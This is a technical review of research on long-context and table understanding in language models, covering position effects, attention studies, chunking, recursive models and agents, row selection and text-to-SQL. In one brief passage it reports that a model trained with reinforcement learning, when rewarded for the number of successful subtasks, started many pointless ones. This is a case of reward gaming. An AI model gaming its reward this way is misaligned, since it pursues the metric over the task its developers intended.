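A text of 2,048 tokens has 2,047 pairs of neighbouring tokens but only one pair at the maximum distance. Many training texts are also shorter than the maximum length. An, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Why Does the Effective Context Length of LLMs Fall Short?*, examined a widely used training collection cut into texts of at most 2,048 tokens and found that distances of 1,536 tokens or more made up less than 5% of the total. *On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* (2025) explains that such rare distances have almost no effect on the training loss, so training does little to improve how the model handles them.

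An and colleagues trained two models with 1.3 billion parameters, one on inputs of up to 2K tokens and one on up to 4K. They measured the longest input in which each model could find at least two of four hidden numbers. The 4K model reached 1,400 tokens after 400 billion tokens of training, while the 2K model needed about a trillion. But both models reached a given length after training on that distance roughly the same number of times. This suggests that how often a model trains on a distance matters more than its nominal context window, though the experiment covered only two models.

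They also found a way to avoid the rare distances without any training. In a text of nine tokens, the distances from the last token back to each of the others, starting with the first, are

8, 7, 6, 5, 4, 3, 2, 1, 0

Their method, STRING, drops the three largest and reuses smaller ones for the far end of the text:

5, 4, 3, 2, 1, 0, 2, 1, 0

A further adjustment makes sure that the nearest tokens still count as nearest. The text itself doesn't change. These are the scores on inputs of up to 128K tokens, before and after:

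| Test | Llama 3.1 8B | Llama 3.1 70B |
|---|---|---|
| RULER, all 13 tasks | 77.0 → 80.0 | 66.6 → 81.7 |
| RULER, aggregation only | 36.2 → 37.6 | 39.8 → 50.0 |
| Finding the value for a key | 42.0 → 83.0 | 2.2 → 76.1 |

Scores for finding the value for a key, a task similar to looking up a shop's sales, improved by 41 points in one model and 74 in the other. The number of competing tokens stayed the same, so the way these models handled distance must have caused much of their difficulty. The 70B model had unusually large room to improve because it started below the much smaller 8B model on every test except aggregation. Aggregation improved far less than lookup, which suggests that better handling of distance won't by itself make a model good at counting.

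Du and colleagues found that accuracy dropped even when the filler was masked. Masked tokens can't take attention away from the evidence, so position is the only one of these explanations that fits the drop. However, the test involved an abnormal jump in position numbers.

Other fixes are harder to interpret. YaRN, which slows RoPE's rotations so that the angles stay within the range seen in training, raised Hu and colleagues' RoPE model from 0% to 99% at 16K and to 44% at 128K. But YaRN also sharpens attention, so the gain could come from either change. Leaving out position encoding doesn't solve the problem, because a model can still infer positions. Between 10,000 and 30,000 training steps, one such model's average score rose from 82.3% to 88.7% at 8K but fell from 42.0% to 1.0% at 128K. Over the same period, each token's position could be predicted more accurately from the model's internal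 states. The model had apparently learned to track position in a way that worked only within its training length, although this evidence is correlational.

The Llama models that STRING improved date from 2024, and developers have since had time to train newer models on more long texts. GPT-6 Astra retrieves information almost perfectly from inputs of up to a million tokens, which suggests that distance is now a much smaller obstacle for the best models.

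### Matching a figure to its shop

A model that handles distance well still has to work out that 421 belongs to Birch, not Alder. A grid shows this directly, but in a line of text the model has to reconstruct the pairing. In *Mixing Mechanisms*, Gur-Arieh, Geva and Geiger (2025) studied how models keep track of such pairs, using simple lists of people and what they love.

Their method is to run a model on two lists and copy its internal state at the last token from one run into the other:

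| | First run | Second run |
|---|---|---|
| Pairs | Ann–ale, Joe–jam, Pete–pie, Tim–tea | Joe–ale, Ann–pie, Pete–jam, Tim–tea |
| Question | What does Tim love? | What does Ann love? |
| Normal answer | tea | pie |

Copying the state from the second run into the first produces a new answer that shows what the state contained. If it held a place ("the second pair"), the model answers "jam". If it held the name "Ann", the model looks up Ann in the first list and answers "ale". If it already pointed to the answer, the model answers "pie".

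The main test on Gemma 2 2B used lists of 20 groups, each linking three items instead of two. The model relied mainly on position for the first and last few groups. For groups in the middle, position alone accounted for only about 20% of the answers. Many other answers came from groups near the correct one, suggesting that the model's position information was only approximate there. The model compensated by using names and direct pointers. The same pattern appeared in nine models with 2 to 72 billion parameters. This evidence is causal because changing the model's internal state changed its answers.

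The blurring appeared as the number of groups grew. If it also happens in tables, it would explain why models sometimes read a neighbouring row and why they find cells in the middle less reliably than those at the top and bottom. But the experiments used sentences, and twenty groups of three items would make a very small table.

Column order could also matter. A model reads from left to right, so when it processes a name, it hasn't yet seen what comes later in the pair. It can use the name to look up something that follows, but it needs a direct pointer for the reverse lookup. In the shop CSV, the model could use the shop's name to answer "What did Birch sell?" but not "Which shop sold 421?" Putting the column that people search by first might therefore help, though Gur-Arieh and colleagues didn't test this.

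### From the whole table to one cell

In *A Closer Look into LLMs for Table Understanding*, Wang, Qin and colleagues (2026) examined the internal workings of 16 open models as they answered 2,000 questions about real tables. A model passes its input through a stack of layers, usually a few dozen. Attention spread over the whole table in the early layers, then narrowed to a few cells in the middle layers. When asked which nation had won the most gold medals, for example, Llama 3.1 8B focused its middle-layer attention on the "China" cell and the "Gold" header. In the late layers, attention widened a little and the table's influence on the output grew.

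The team then blocked all attention to the table in one quarter of the layers at a time. Blocking it in the first or second quarter lowered accuracy by 44 to 65 points. The effect of blocking it in the last quarter depended on the model family. TAMA, a table model based on Llama, lost only 6.5 points, so its earlier layers had already extracted the necessary information from the table. The Qwen models lost a lot of accuracy whichever quarter was blocked.

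Blocking all attention to the table shows when a model needs access to it, but not that the broad early scan is useful in itself. The block also removes whatever else the affected layers do with the table, such as connecting cells to their headers.

The link between the narrowing and correct answers is only correlational. For 200 lookup questions, the team listed the 20 cells that received the most attention in the middle layers. When the list included the right cell, Llama answered correctly 65.6% of the time and Qwen2.5-7B 71.2%. The list missed the right cell in 52.8% of Llama's wrong answers and 74.4% of Qwen's, so nearly half of Llama's errors occurred even though the right cell was on the list.

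Twenty cells is also generous. The tables averaged 650 to 1,000 tokens, so at about five tokens per cell, the list covered a tenth or more of the cells in a typical table.

Wider attention didn't necessarily lead to more errors. HTML tables spread the early layers' attention over more tokens than Markdown tables did, but accuracy in the two formats usually differed by only a point or two. The difference between the formats in the model's internal states also shrank in later layers. On short tables, models seem able to compensate for diffuse attention in the early layers.

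Wang and colleagues did not vary table length, so their results can't show whether the middle layers miss more cells as rows are added. In larger models, attention stayed narrow across more layers, which might give them more chances to find the right cell in a long table.

### Does a model's internal state drift?

A different proposal is that accumulating text gradually pushes a model's internal state off course. In *Shadows in the Attention*, Wei, Wang and colleagues (2025) tested six models with 1 to 8 billion parameters, adding 15 rounds of text to questions from TruthfulQA, a test of common misconceptions. One series of additions was mostly accurate with some subtle errors, and the other was misleading or distracting. The measured hallucination rate climbed to about 90% in the first series and 100% in the second. Over the same rounds, most measures of internal change rose and then levelled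 off.

The team concludes that drift causes hallucination and that after about six rounds attention "locks", making errors hard to correct. The published numbers don't support this:

- One measure of change in attention levels off at 0.69, but its highest possible value is ln 2, or 0.693. It had already reached 0.67 after the first round.
- Another measure compares how the model ranks tokens by attention. Its values are identical to four decimal places for the two Qwen models in every published round, so it probably reflects the length of the text and not what either model does with it.
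- Attention entropy tends to rise when there are more tokens to attend to, as the softmax formula implies.
- The distance between the model's final states with and without the added text avoids these problems, but it doesn't rise steadily. For Llama 3 8B, it went from 0.19 to 0.24 and back to 0.21. For Qwen2.5-1.5B, it fell from 0.15 to 0.12.

The hallucination rates are doubtful too. From the seventh round on, all six models get exactly the same score for similarity to the reference answer. Another score, based on shared words, shrinks almost exactly in proportion to the amount of text added. Both patterns would appear if the scoring program read the added text along with the model's answer. In that case, the rates are weak evidence about what the models wrote.

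Even with reliable scores, this design couldn't isolate the effect of length, because each round added misleading material as well as tokens. Wei and colleagues also describe their evidence as causal, although they recorded the models' internal states without altering them.

Hu and colleagues measured changes in attention more carefully by ending each longer input with the same 8K tokens and comparing attention from the same final 16 tokens at every length. Attention in the ordinary model spread out as they added earlier text, and sharpening the attention reduced that change by about half.

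## Splitting a large input into subtasks

If thousands of other rows draw the model's attention away from the right cell, one remedy is to show it fewer rows at a time. A program splits the table into chunks, the model answers a small question about each chunk, and the program combines the answers. This method also suits calculating totals, unlike having the model recite the relevant rows first.

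### Counting complaints in 10,000 reviews

Suppose a company has a table of 10,000 app reviews and wants to know how many complain about crashes. No column records this, so something has to read every review. At 49 tokens per row, the average for app reviews in Oolong, the table comes to about 490,000 tokens. The procedure has four steps:

1. Cut the table between rows into 50 chunks of 200 rows, or about 9,800 tokens each.
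2. Repeat the column names at the top of every chunk, and give each row its number in the full table.
3. Ask the same small question of each chunk: "List the numbers of the rows that complain about crashes, or answer 'none'."
4. Have a program count the row numbers in each list and add up the counts.

With invented numbers, the result might look like this:

| Chunk | Rows | Model's list | Count |
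|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1–200 | 14, 31, 87, … | 23 |
| 2 | 201–400 | 206, 255, 319, … | 17 |
| 3–49 | 401–9,800 | … | 1,041 |
| 50 | 9,801–10,000 | 9,812, 9,840, … | 19 |
| Total | | | 1,100 |

A list of row numbers from the model is easier to check than a count alone. The program can reject a row number that appears twice or lies outside the chunk, and a person can look up a few of the rows. *TabScope* (2026), a method that cuts tables down before a model reads them, likewise keeps the rows it counted so that a model can verify the filter.

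If the instructions take 100 tokens, repeating them 50 times adds 5,000 tokens, about 1% of the input. Each call also has its own output limit, so the model has room to write something about each of the 200 reviews.

Splitting a table of 10,000 reviews into chunks of 200 reduces errors only if the model judges each row more accurately in the shorter chunk, or if it would otherwise have run out of room and guessed. A model that misjudges one row in 1,000 at any length will misjudge about ten of the reviews whether it reads them in one call or fifty.

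### Which questions split cleanly

A question splits cleanly if each chunk can return a short answer that contains everything the final answer needs:

| Question | Each chunk returns | The program |
|---|---|---|
| Count | A count | Adds the counts |
| Sum | A sum | Adds the sums |
| Maximum | Its largest value | Takes the largest |
| Average | A sum and a count | Divides total sum by total count |
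| Second-smallest value | Its two smallest values | Sorts them and takes the second |
| Most common label | A count for every label | Adds the counts, then compares |

Applying the original question to each chunk of a table sometimes produces a wrong final answer. If 200 shops average 400 in sales and a last chunk of 50 shops averages 500, the average of the two averages is 450, but the true average is 420. *When Does Divide and Conquer Work for Long Context LLM?* (Xu, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) gives another example, finding the second-smallest value. If one chunk has sales of 385, 412 and 700, another has 390, 395 and 800, and each returns only its second-smallest value, the program receives 412 and 395 but not the right answer, 390.

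Other questions don't split this way:

- **Median.** The chunks (1, 2, 9), (3, 4, 10) and (11, 12, 13) have medians of 2, 4 and 12. The median of those is 4, but the median of all nine numbers is 9. Each chunk would have to return all its values, or a tally of them.
- **Distinct values.** A customer who appears in two chunks counts twice if each chunk returns only a number. Returning the names fixes this, but the lists can be long, and the program will treat "Alder" and "Alder Ltd" as two customers.
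- **Comparisons between distant rows.** To find the shop whose sales rose most from January to March, the model needs both months in the same chunk. Sorting by shop before cutting solves this particular case.
- **Joins.** A join matches the rows of two tables, such as sales and managers. If each table has 50 chunks, any of the 2,500 pairs of chunks could contain a match.

Xu and colleagues describe the overall loss as a product of three fractions:

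share of score kept = share kept after cutting × share kept after merging × share kept after reading errors

If splitting the input keeps 95% of the achievable score and the other two steps keep 90% each, the system keeps 77%. Even a better model can't raise the result above 95%. In one task, a model had to name a masked speaker in a script of 128,000 tokens, using clues scattered throughout. Chunking did badly because no chunk held enough of the story. On tasks such as finding the k-th smallest number in a long list, chunking usually beat reading the whole input at once.

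They also prove that splitting eventually outperforms using a single model as the input grows, assuming that the single model's loss grows faster than linearly with length while the loss per chunk stays bounded. These assumptions fitted some of their results with 2024 models, but they may not hold for a newer model at the lengths people use.

### Where errors enter

Without column names, a row such as "Fir,North,398,412" doesn't show whether 398 is sales or returns. *PARTAB* (2026), a system that answers questions from parts of a table, therefore gives every part its column names, a group name and its range of rows.

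A program that cuts by token count can also slice a row in half. *Trained Agentic Context Management* (Sandlund, 2026) handles this by assigning each item to the reader whose range it starts in. If the last item is cut off, the reader fetches 200 more tokens at a time until it has the whole item. Overlapping chunks are riskier for counts, since both readers may count a row in the overlap. They may not help much with other questions either. Xu and colleagues tried a 1,000-token overlap with Llama-3.1-70B and found mixed, mostly marginal benefits.

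Splitting a table can separate rows from a heading that appears only once, above the whole group, as in many spreadsheets. If "North" appears above 300 shops and the table is split after the 200th, the last 100 shops lose their region. The program should therefore copy the region into every row before splitting the table.

Splitting a table also gives the model more chances to invent an answer to a lookup question. If someone asks for Alder's sales in a table of 50 chunks, the model has to recognize that 49 of them don't contain the answer. Suppose it invents an answer 1.2% of the time when the information is missing, the lowest rate Roig found at 32,000 tokens. If the chunks are independent, the chance of at least one invention is then 45%. PARTAB tells the model to reply "I cannot find it" when a chunk doesn't contain the answer. Asking for the row number along with the value would let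 the program check the answer against the table.

The last source of error is using a model to merge the results. A program can easily add 50 counts, but a model can drop or misread one. Sandlund trained a model to split a document in half repeatedly, count items in the smallest pieces, and pass the counts back up to be merged. Small errors in labelling and merging compounded as the documents grew.

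### Letting the model write the program

Fixed chunks require someone to choose the pieces and the small question in advance. Zhang, Kraska and Khattab (2025), in *Recursive Language Models*, leave both to the model. Their system stores the input as a variable in a Python session and tells the model only how long it is, how it begins and how to access it. The model then works in a loop:

1. It writes code, for example to print the first ten lines or search for a keyword.
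2. The session runs the code and returns a shortened version of whatever it prints.
3. The code can also send any piece of the input to another model and store the reply in a variable.
4. The loop ends when the model gives an answer or names the variable that holds it.

A few lines of code can start hundreds of calls, and neither the full input nor the replies have to pass through the main model's context window.

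The main experiments use GPT-5 to write the code and the cheaper GPT-5-mini to read the pieces. "Code only" means the program can't call a model. With one level, it can call ordinary models, and with three levels, the models it calls can also write code and make their own calls.

| Task | Input tokens | GPT-5 reads everything | Code only | One level | Three levels |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Questions about code | 23K–4.2M | 24.0 | 58.0 | 62.0 | 58.0 |
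| Research over 1,000 documents | 6M–11M | 0.0 | 88.0 | 91.3 | 92.0 |
| Oolong | 131K | 44.0 | 36.0 | 56.0 | 58.0 |
| Oolong-Pairs | 32K | 0.1 | 43.9 | 58.0 | 76.0 |

The second row has a zero only because the documents don't fit in GPT-5's window of 272,000 tokens. Oolong is the closest to a table question, and code alone scores lower on it than direct reading. Its entries have no labels, so code alone has to guess them from keywords. Adding model calls raises the score by 20 points, which puts it 12 points above direct reading. But this version of Oolong has only 50 questions, so that lead amounts to about six questions.

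Oolong-Pairs asks for every pair of users who meet some condition. This task can be split, although it looks like a join that can't be. In one example, Qwen3-Coder had the 787 entries labelled in batches of 100, found 131 users who met the condition, and used ordinary code to generate all 8,515 pairs. No model call had to compare two distant rows. The same approach works for many questions on the list of hard cases, as long as the model only has to judge each row separately and the program does the rest. GPT-5's near-zero score on Oolong-Pairs may also be partly due to the length of the answers.

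Adding levels of recursion doesn't always help. Qwen3-Coder scored 48.0 on Oolong with one level and 26.0 with two. Zhang and colleagues attribute the drop to the model's frequent syntax errors, which spread to more calls when recursion is deeper.

The paper also describes several failures. In the Oolong-Pairs example, Qwen3-Coder already had its list of pairs in a variable after the first step. It then redid the work five times, ignored the stored list and wrote out a wrong answer itself, at a cost of $1.12. In another run, it had to decide which of two labels was more common among 3,182 entries. Its code covered only the first 1,000, and although the answer happened to be right, the same shortcut would make an exact count wrong. Other models ran out of output tokens while reasoning, or submitted their plan as the final answer.

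*Think, But Don't Overthink* (2026) reproduced the method with other models. On Oolong, one level of recursion raised DeepSeek v3.2's score from 0% to 42.1%. Guessing would score above 0%, so the model probably produced no usable answers when it read the input directly. On a simple search for one hidden fact, recursion lowered the same model's accuracy from 100% to 70% and raised the time per question from 3.6 to 344.5 seconds. Each figure comes from one run of 20 questions, so the drop in accuracy is six questions, but chance is unlikely to explain a slowdown of nearly a hundredfold.

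### Agents that call agents

Lumer and colleagues (2026), in *Recursive Agent Harnesses*, replace the bare model calls with full agents. A main agent writes a script that starts many others in parallel, each of which can open files, run code and start agents of its own. They tested this on 199 Oolong questions with inputs from 1,000 to 4 million tokens:

| Method | Score |
|---|---|
| GPT-5 reads the whole input | 59.2 |
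| Recursive language model, GPT-5 | 64.4 |
| Codex coding agent, GPT-5 | 71.8 |
| Recursive agents, GPT-5 | 81.4 |
| Recursive agents, Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 89.8 |

Lumer and colleagues took the first three scores from earlier work by Cao and colleagues and didn't rerun the tests. About 60 of the 199 inputs are also too long for GPT-5's context window, so its score of 59.2 is weak evidence of how well it reads an input that fits.

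The GPT-5 results that Bertsch and colleagues published for single lengths allow a rough check:

| Length | GPT-5 reads everything (Bertsch and colleagues) | Recursive agents, GPT-5 |
|---|---|---|
| 8K | 85.6 | 94.5 |
| 16K | 84.5 | 93.0 |
| 32K | 76.1 | 86.7 |
| 64K | 61.2 | 92.3 |
| 128K | 46.4 | 73.3 |

The questions differ, and the agents answered only about 15 at each length. Still, a lead of 27 to 31 points at the two longest lengths is probably real, which suggests that splitting helped GPT-5 with inputs it could have read whole.

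Lumer and colleagues credit the gain over recursive language models to the agents' tools, since they say the older method can't run code. But recursive language models work by writing and running Python. The paper also reports that every run produced a script to start other agents, but later blames some errors on runs in which the main agent answered directly without one. The scores may well be right, but the explanation for them is less well supported. The agents still scored only 69.3 on questions with a numerical answer, compared with 86.5 or more on questions about labels, users or comparisons.

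Models can also learn to delegate. In *Recursive Agent Optimization*, Gandhi, Chakraborty and colleagues (2026) used reinforcement learning to train a 30-billion-parameter model, rewarding it for solving its own task and for the share of its subtasks that succeeded. When they rewarded the number of successful subtasks in a simpler test, the model started many pointless ones. On Oolong's game transcripts, the trained model scored 0.320, against 0.203 for a model trained to work alone. The solo model's training window was too small for a whole transcript, so it had learned to search for keywords, and its score is therefore a poor estimate of how well a model would do by reading the transcript directly. Nearly all the successful runs used only one level of delegation, so splitting the input once seems to be enough for this kind of task.

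### Piece of Table

Splitting can also find the relevant part of a table, which a model then reads in one go. *Piece of Table* (Lee, Kim and colleagues, 2024; published at ACL 2026) slides a window of four rows by four columns across the table, one step at a time. A fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B marks the relevant cells in each window. The program merges all the marked cells into a smaller table and repeats the process until the table stops changing.

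Suppose the question is which northern shops sold more than 400, and the table is so wide that "Region" and "Sales" never appear in the same window. One window yields the northern shops, and another yields the shops with sales over 400. The merged table contains the shops that meet either condition, so it includes Alder, which meets both, but also Birch (South, 421) and Cedar (North, 385), which each meet only one. The model that answers the question can then apply both conditions together to remove the extra shops.

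The scores on WikiSQL, a set of simple questions about Wikipedia tables, show the same preference for keeping too much:

| Method | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|
| Piece of Table, first pass | 19.2 | 99.7 |
| Piece of Table, second pass | 56.9 | 99.2 |
| Piece of Table, final | 60.9 | 99.1 |
| Same model, whole table at once | 89.3 | 93.2 |

High recall is the right priority, because the answering model can ignore an extra row but can't recover a missing one. However, recall fell to 94.4% when 20 to 270 rows belonged in the answer, and a count is likely to be wrong if rows are missing.

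The final answers improved modestly. GPT-3.5's accuracy rose from 69.5% to 75.5% on WikiSQL and from 60.8% to 63.7% on WikiTableQuestions. A stronger system improved only from 73.6% to 74.2% on WikiTableQuestions. These tables average 19 to 26 rows, so the gains come from removing irrelevant cells and don't show that the method works on thousands of rows. Even on these small tables, widening the window to cover every column lowered accuracy in one test from 90.1% to 86.0%.

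### When reading the whole input is better

Sandlund provides the clearest comparison by length. A small model, Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, learned to split documents and pass the pieces to copies of itself, each limited to 8,000 tokens. GPT-5.4 read the same documents whole. RULER, unlike Oolong, consists mostly of retrieval tasks.

| Document length | Oolong, GPT-5.4 whole | Oolong, small model split | RULER, GPT-5.4 whole | RULER, small model split |
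|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10K | 71.8 | 60.6 | 95.4 | 94.9 |
| 20K | 66.6 | 54.0 | 93.8 | 94.9 |
| 40K | 60.0 | 53.5 | 95.4 | 92.9 |
| 80K | 53.9 | 56.1 | 95.4 | 88.5 |
| 160K | 55.6 | 46.4 | 92.9 | 86.8 |
| 320K | 47.9 | 47.0 | 95.4 | 85.8 |

On Oolong inputs of up to 40,000 tokens, reading the whole document scores higher than splitting it. Sandlund describes the two methods as equal beyond that length, but at 160,000 tokens GPT-5.4 scores nine points higher when it reads the whole document. That difference is only about three questions, since each length has 30. On RULER, splitting scores lower at every length but one, and the gap grows with length.

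The type of task explains much of the RULER result. With the input split, the model found hidden facts perfectly at every length, but its score for listing the most common words fell from 100 to 18. The method used to merge the results discards information, and words that are common overall may not stand out in any one piece. Returning a full count of the words in each piece could have avoided this.

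GPT-5.4 is also a much stronger model, so this comparison doesn't isolate the effect of splitting. When the untrained small model read the whole input, it scored 53.6 on Oolong at 10,000 tokens, 55.8 at 20,000 and 38.8 at 40,000. With splitting, the score was 7 points higher at 10,000 tokens, 2 lower at 20,000 and 15 higher at 40,000, though some of the gain could come from the training.

Zhang and colleagues found that their method consistently beat GPT-5 only above about 16,000 tokens. *Recursive Language Models Meet Uncertainty* (2026) found that recursion often did worse than the plain model on inputs that fit in its context window. The length at which splitting starts to help probably depends on the model and the question. That length should rise as models get better at reading long inputs, and none of these comparisons includes a frontier model from the second half of 2026. For a single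 lookup in a table that fits comfortably in the context window, one call is the sensible default.

### Calls and cost

The number of calls varies enormously:

| Method | Model calls | Cost or time per question |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 reads everything (Oolong, 131K) | 1 | $0.14 |
| Recursive language model, GPT-5, one level (same task) | Around ten for a simple task | $0.43 |
| Fixed chunks, 10,000 reviews | 50 | About 1% more input than one reading |
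| Recursive agents | Up to one per entry | Not measured |
| Trained delegation (Gandhi and colleagues) | Not reported | 175 seconds, against 13 working alone |
| Piece of Table, 10,000 rows by 6 columns | About 30,000 in the first pass | Not measured |

The last figure comes from moving the window one step at a time, which gives 9,997 positions down the table and three across. That many positions make the method impractical for a table of this size unless the window moves in larger steps.

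Letting the model decide how to split the input also makes the cost unpredictable. On Oolong, the standard deviation of the recursive model's cost was $0.85, twice the average cost, because a few runs went on far too long. Across all tasks, though, its median run was cheaper than GPT-5's median run when reading the input directly. Qwen3-Coder made about 500 calls in a typical correct Oolong run, even when instructed to limit them. Sandlund gave Claude Opus 4.6 the splitting tools without any training. A test of 100 questions cost over $300, and the model still overcounted.

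Zhang and colleagues made their calls one after another, which slowed their system down. Calls on fixed chunks can run in parallel, and the user knows how many there will be before the first one starts.

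## Selecting rows and computing outside the model

Even when a program splits a table into chunks, models still read every row. Many questions about clean columns don't require this. *TableRouter* (Bolourani, Lin and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of finding the average price of Toyotas made after 2015 in a table of 48,213 car listings, where only 1,284 rows qualify.

Row retrieval shortens the input by using a search tool to pick the rows that seem most relevant, so the model reads only those. At 20 tokens per row, a 2,000-token prompt would hold 100 listings. Even if the tool works perfectly and returns a random sample of 100 of the 1,284 recent Toyotas, the sample's average price will typically be off by about $1,000, assuming prices have a standard deviation of $10,000. The sample is less useful for finding the cheapest car, which it has only an 8% chance of including, or for counting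 the cars, because the model can't tell from it how many are missing.

A database query uses all 1,284 rows:

```
SELECT AVG(price) FROM listings WHERE make = 'Toyota' AND year > 2015
```

The result in the example is 24,890, which takes a few tokens, while the rows take about 26,000. But an average doesn't give the price of a single listing, such as 31907, so the model needs that listing's row to answer a question about its price.

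### How TableRouter chooses

TableRouter prepares both kinds of evidence and sends one of them to the model:

1. **Index.** The program writes out each row with its column names, and a small text encoder turns it into a vector, a list of numbers that comes out similar for texts with similar meanings. The program also records which rows contain each word and each cell value. It does this once per table.
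2. **Match.** It looks for values in the question that also appear in cells, such as "Toyota" or "31907". It then scores each row by similarity of meaning, shared words and matching values.
3. **Compute.** Word rules work out the conditions, the operation and the column. The program calculates counts, sums, averages and other statistics over every matching row of the full table.
4. **Choose.** It sends statistics if the question contains a cue such as "average", "how many" or "more than", and if at least one statistic fits the question's wording, for example by using a column that the question names. Otherwise it sends rows, plus summaries of whole columns. Very small tables always take this second route.
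5. **Answer.** The language model receives up to 600 tokens of statistics and supporting rows, or up to 2,000 tokens of rows and summaries, and answers in one call.

Rare values count for more in the second step. If a value appears in r of the table's n rows, its weight is

ln(n / r) / ln(n)

with a minimum of 0.2. A listing number that appears once gets a weight of 1. If 5,000 of the listings are Toyotas, "Toyota" gets 0.21.

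The word rules are fast but crude. They treat "best" as a request for a maximum, so they could send a question about a listing titled "Best Camry in town" to the wrong route. The rules wrongly sent 244 of 1,200 lookup questions to the statistics route.

### Tables held back until the end

Bolourani and colleagues fixed their method before choosing 299 questions from databases they hadn't used. The 55 tables have between 10,000 and about 187,000 rows. These are the results for Qwen2.5-7B:

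| What the model receives | Average prompt (tokens) | Correct |
|---|---|---|
| The first part of the table | 23,479 | 9.0% |
| Rows from a keyword search | 2,144 | 13.4% |
| Rows from a search by meaning | 2,142 | 11.7% |
| Rows shortened by a text compressor | 1,517 | 16.4% |
| TableRouter, rows and summaries only | 1,931 | 20.1% |
| TableRouter, statistics wherever possible | 654 | 35.5% |
| TableRouter | 969 | 35.8% |

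TableRouter answered 107 questions correctly, while the text compressor, the best competing method, answered 49. Almost all of the gain comes from computing, because a version of TableRouter that uses statistics wherever possible does as well as the full system.

The comparison with outside methods is a weak test, though, because none of them runs a program on the table. It leaves out text-to-SQL, in which a model writes a query and a database runs it. Text-to-SQL is the obvious method to compare against, since every question in the source collection has an SQL query. TableRouter also gets nearly two-thirds of the questions wrong.

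Rows are better evidence than statistics for lookups. On the 1,200 lookup questions from the benchmark by Qiu and colleagues, Qwen2.5-7B scored 79.8% with rows and summaries only, 75.9% with TableRouter and 64.0% with statistics wherever possible. Row retrieval had mixed results. Compared with giving the model roughly the first 24,000 tokens of the table, using keyword search to select 2,000 tokens raised Qwen2.5-7B's score from 66.2% to 71.0% but lowered the newer Qwen3.5-9B's from 84.1% to 80.2%. Searching by meaning was much worse for both models, at 54.3% and 59.7% respectively. It represents each row as a single vector, which can easily lose the one name or number that matters.

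More surprisingly, TableRouter does badly on averages. In a follow-up test with 1,660 more varied questions on the same tables, it scored 44.2% with Qwen2.5-7B, while rows and summaries alone scored 49.0%. Statistics helped with counts (47.1% against 25.4%), but rows and summaries did 20 points better on averages and 25 points better on differences. Bolourani and colleagues point out that a correctly calculated average still gives the wrong answer if it covers the wrong rows.

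The format of the test probably matters too, because its questions are multiple-choice and the wrong numerical options are far from the right one. For the Toyotas, a model that estimated $23,900 from a sample would easily pick $24,890 over $6,222.50, $49,780 and $74,670. A sample is good enough for that kind of average but gives little idea of a count.

TableRouter's index also takes a long time to build. On the largest tables in one benchmark, the first answer took a median of 859 seconds, compared with 109 for reading the start of the table. Once the index exists, a typical answer takes 0.4 seconds instead of 0.9, so the method suits tables that people query many times.

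### When the model already has every row

Statistics might help only because the rows don't fit in the prompt. To check, Bolourani and colleagues chose 45 questions for which all the necessary rows fit within 2,000 tokens. They asked each question once with only those rows and once with the rows' count, sum, average, minimum and maximum added:

| Model | Rows only | Rows and statistics |
|---|---|---|
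| Qwen2.5-7B | 40.0% | 80.0% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 37.8% | 71.1% |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 86.7% | 93.3% |

The two older models evidently had trouble using rows they had been given. But 41 of the questions ask for a count and the other four for a sum, so the added statistics may contain the answer. In that case, the models only had to pick the right number out of five, and Qwen2.5-7B still failed nine times. The experimenters also used the correct queries to select the rows, so the test does not cover finding them.

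Qwen3.5-9B answered only three more questions correctly, which could be chance. A newer model of about the same size can usually count a short list by itself, so this benefit of statistics should shrink as models improve, but 1,284 rows still won't fit in 2,000 tokens.

### Clean columns and free text

A query needs columns to work on. *Same Content, Different Representations* introduces a benchmark, RePairTQA, that tests this by presenting the same facts in two ways. One version of each table has ordinary columns. In the other, a program merges several columns into one column of sentences, using templates that GPT-4o wrote. The shop table might end up like this:

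| Store | Description |
|---|---|
| Alder | This shop in the North had sales of 412. |
| Birch | This shop in the South had sales of 421. |

A query that adds up "Sales" now fails, because no such column exists. A model that reads the table can still find every figure.

The benchmark compares models that read the table, two text-to-SQL systems, and two hybrids that mix SQL with reading. A "long" table here has at least 100 rows but still fits in the models' context windows. Combining the lookups and multi-step questions on single tables gives these percentages correct:

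| Method | Short, columns | Short, free text | Long, columns | Long, free text |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o reads the table | 54.5 | 52.0 | 28.9 | 27.1 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro reads the table | 79.5 | 76.5 | 45.8 | 39.9 |
| Simple text-to-SQL | 77.0 | 50.7 | 62.9 | 41.1 |
| XiYan (text-to-SQL) | 74.7 | 33.4 | 61.0 | 25.0 |
| Weaver (hybrid) | 63.0 | 57.2 | 36.9 | 35.4 |
| H-STAR (hybrid) | 53.6 | 53.6 | 12.8 | 11.6 |

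On long tables with clean columns, simple text-to-SQL answers more than twice as many questions correctly as GPT-4o does by reading the table. In one example, the task is to find the ID of the youngest user in a table with hundreds of rows. The query finds the lowest age and returns user 7828. The models that read the table give arbitrary large IDs, and H-STAR responds that the task is impossible because so many ages are missing.

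Reading a longer table explains only part of the drop in scores from short to long tables. Simple text-to-SQL loses 14 points, although the model that writes the query sees only the column names and a few sample values, regardless of the number of rows. The questions about long tables are therefore probably harder. GPT-4o loses 26 points and Gemini 34, so as a very rough estimate, reading the longer table accounts for 12 and 20 of those points, respectively.

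SQL loses much of its advantage on free text. XiYan falls from 61.0% to 25.0% on long tables, and from 69.6% to 24.1% across the whole benchmark. Simple text-to-SQL scores 41.1% on long tables of free text, which still beats GPT-4o and both hybrids. However, Gemini 2.5 Pro, which is better than GPT-4o at reading tables directly, nearly matches it with 39.9%. Real notes would be harder to query than these sentences, which follow a few templates. The program also picked columns at random to merge into text, so some questions could still rely on unmerged columns.

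Missing column names have a similar effect. On short web tables with incomplete headers, simple text-to-SQL got 24.3% of lookups right, compared with 71.6% for GPT-4o and 88.2% for H-STAR.

### Looking up names and values first

Text-to-SQL can fail on a clean table if the model guesses wrong about how a value is written. For example, a query for "television" finds nothing if the table uses "tv". *TableRAG* (Chen, Miculicich and colleagues, 2024) addresses this by searching for column names and cell values instead of whole rows.

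In one example, a user asks for the average price of wallets. The model first suggests search terms, such as "product" and "price" for columns and "wallet" for cells. A search tool returns the closest matches, which might show that "wallet" appears in the "description" column. The model then writes code that selects those rows and averages their prices. The rows themselves never need to go in the prompt, so its length stays about the same as the table grows. The search tool stores each distinct value only once, up to a limit of 10,000 values, so a column such as "Region" may need only a few entries.

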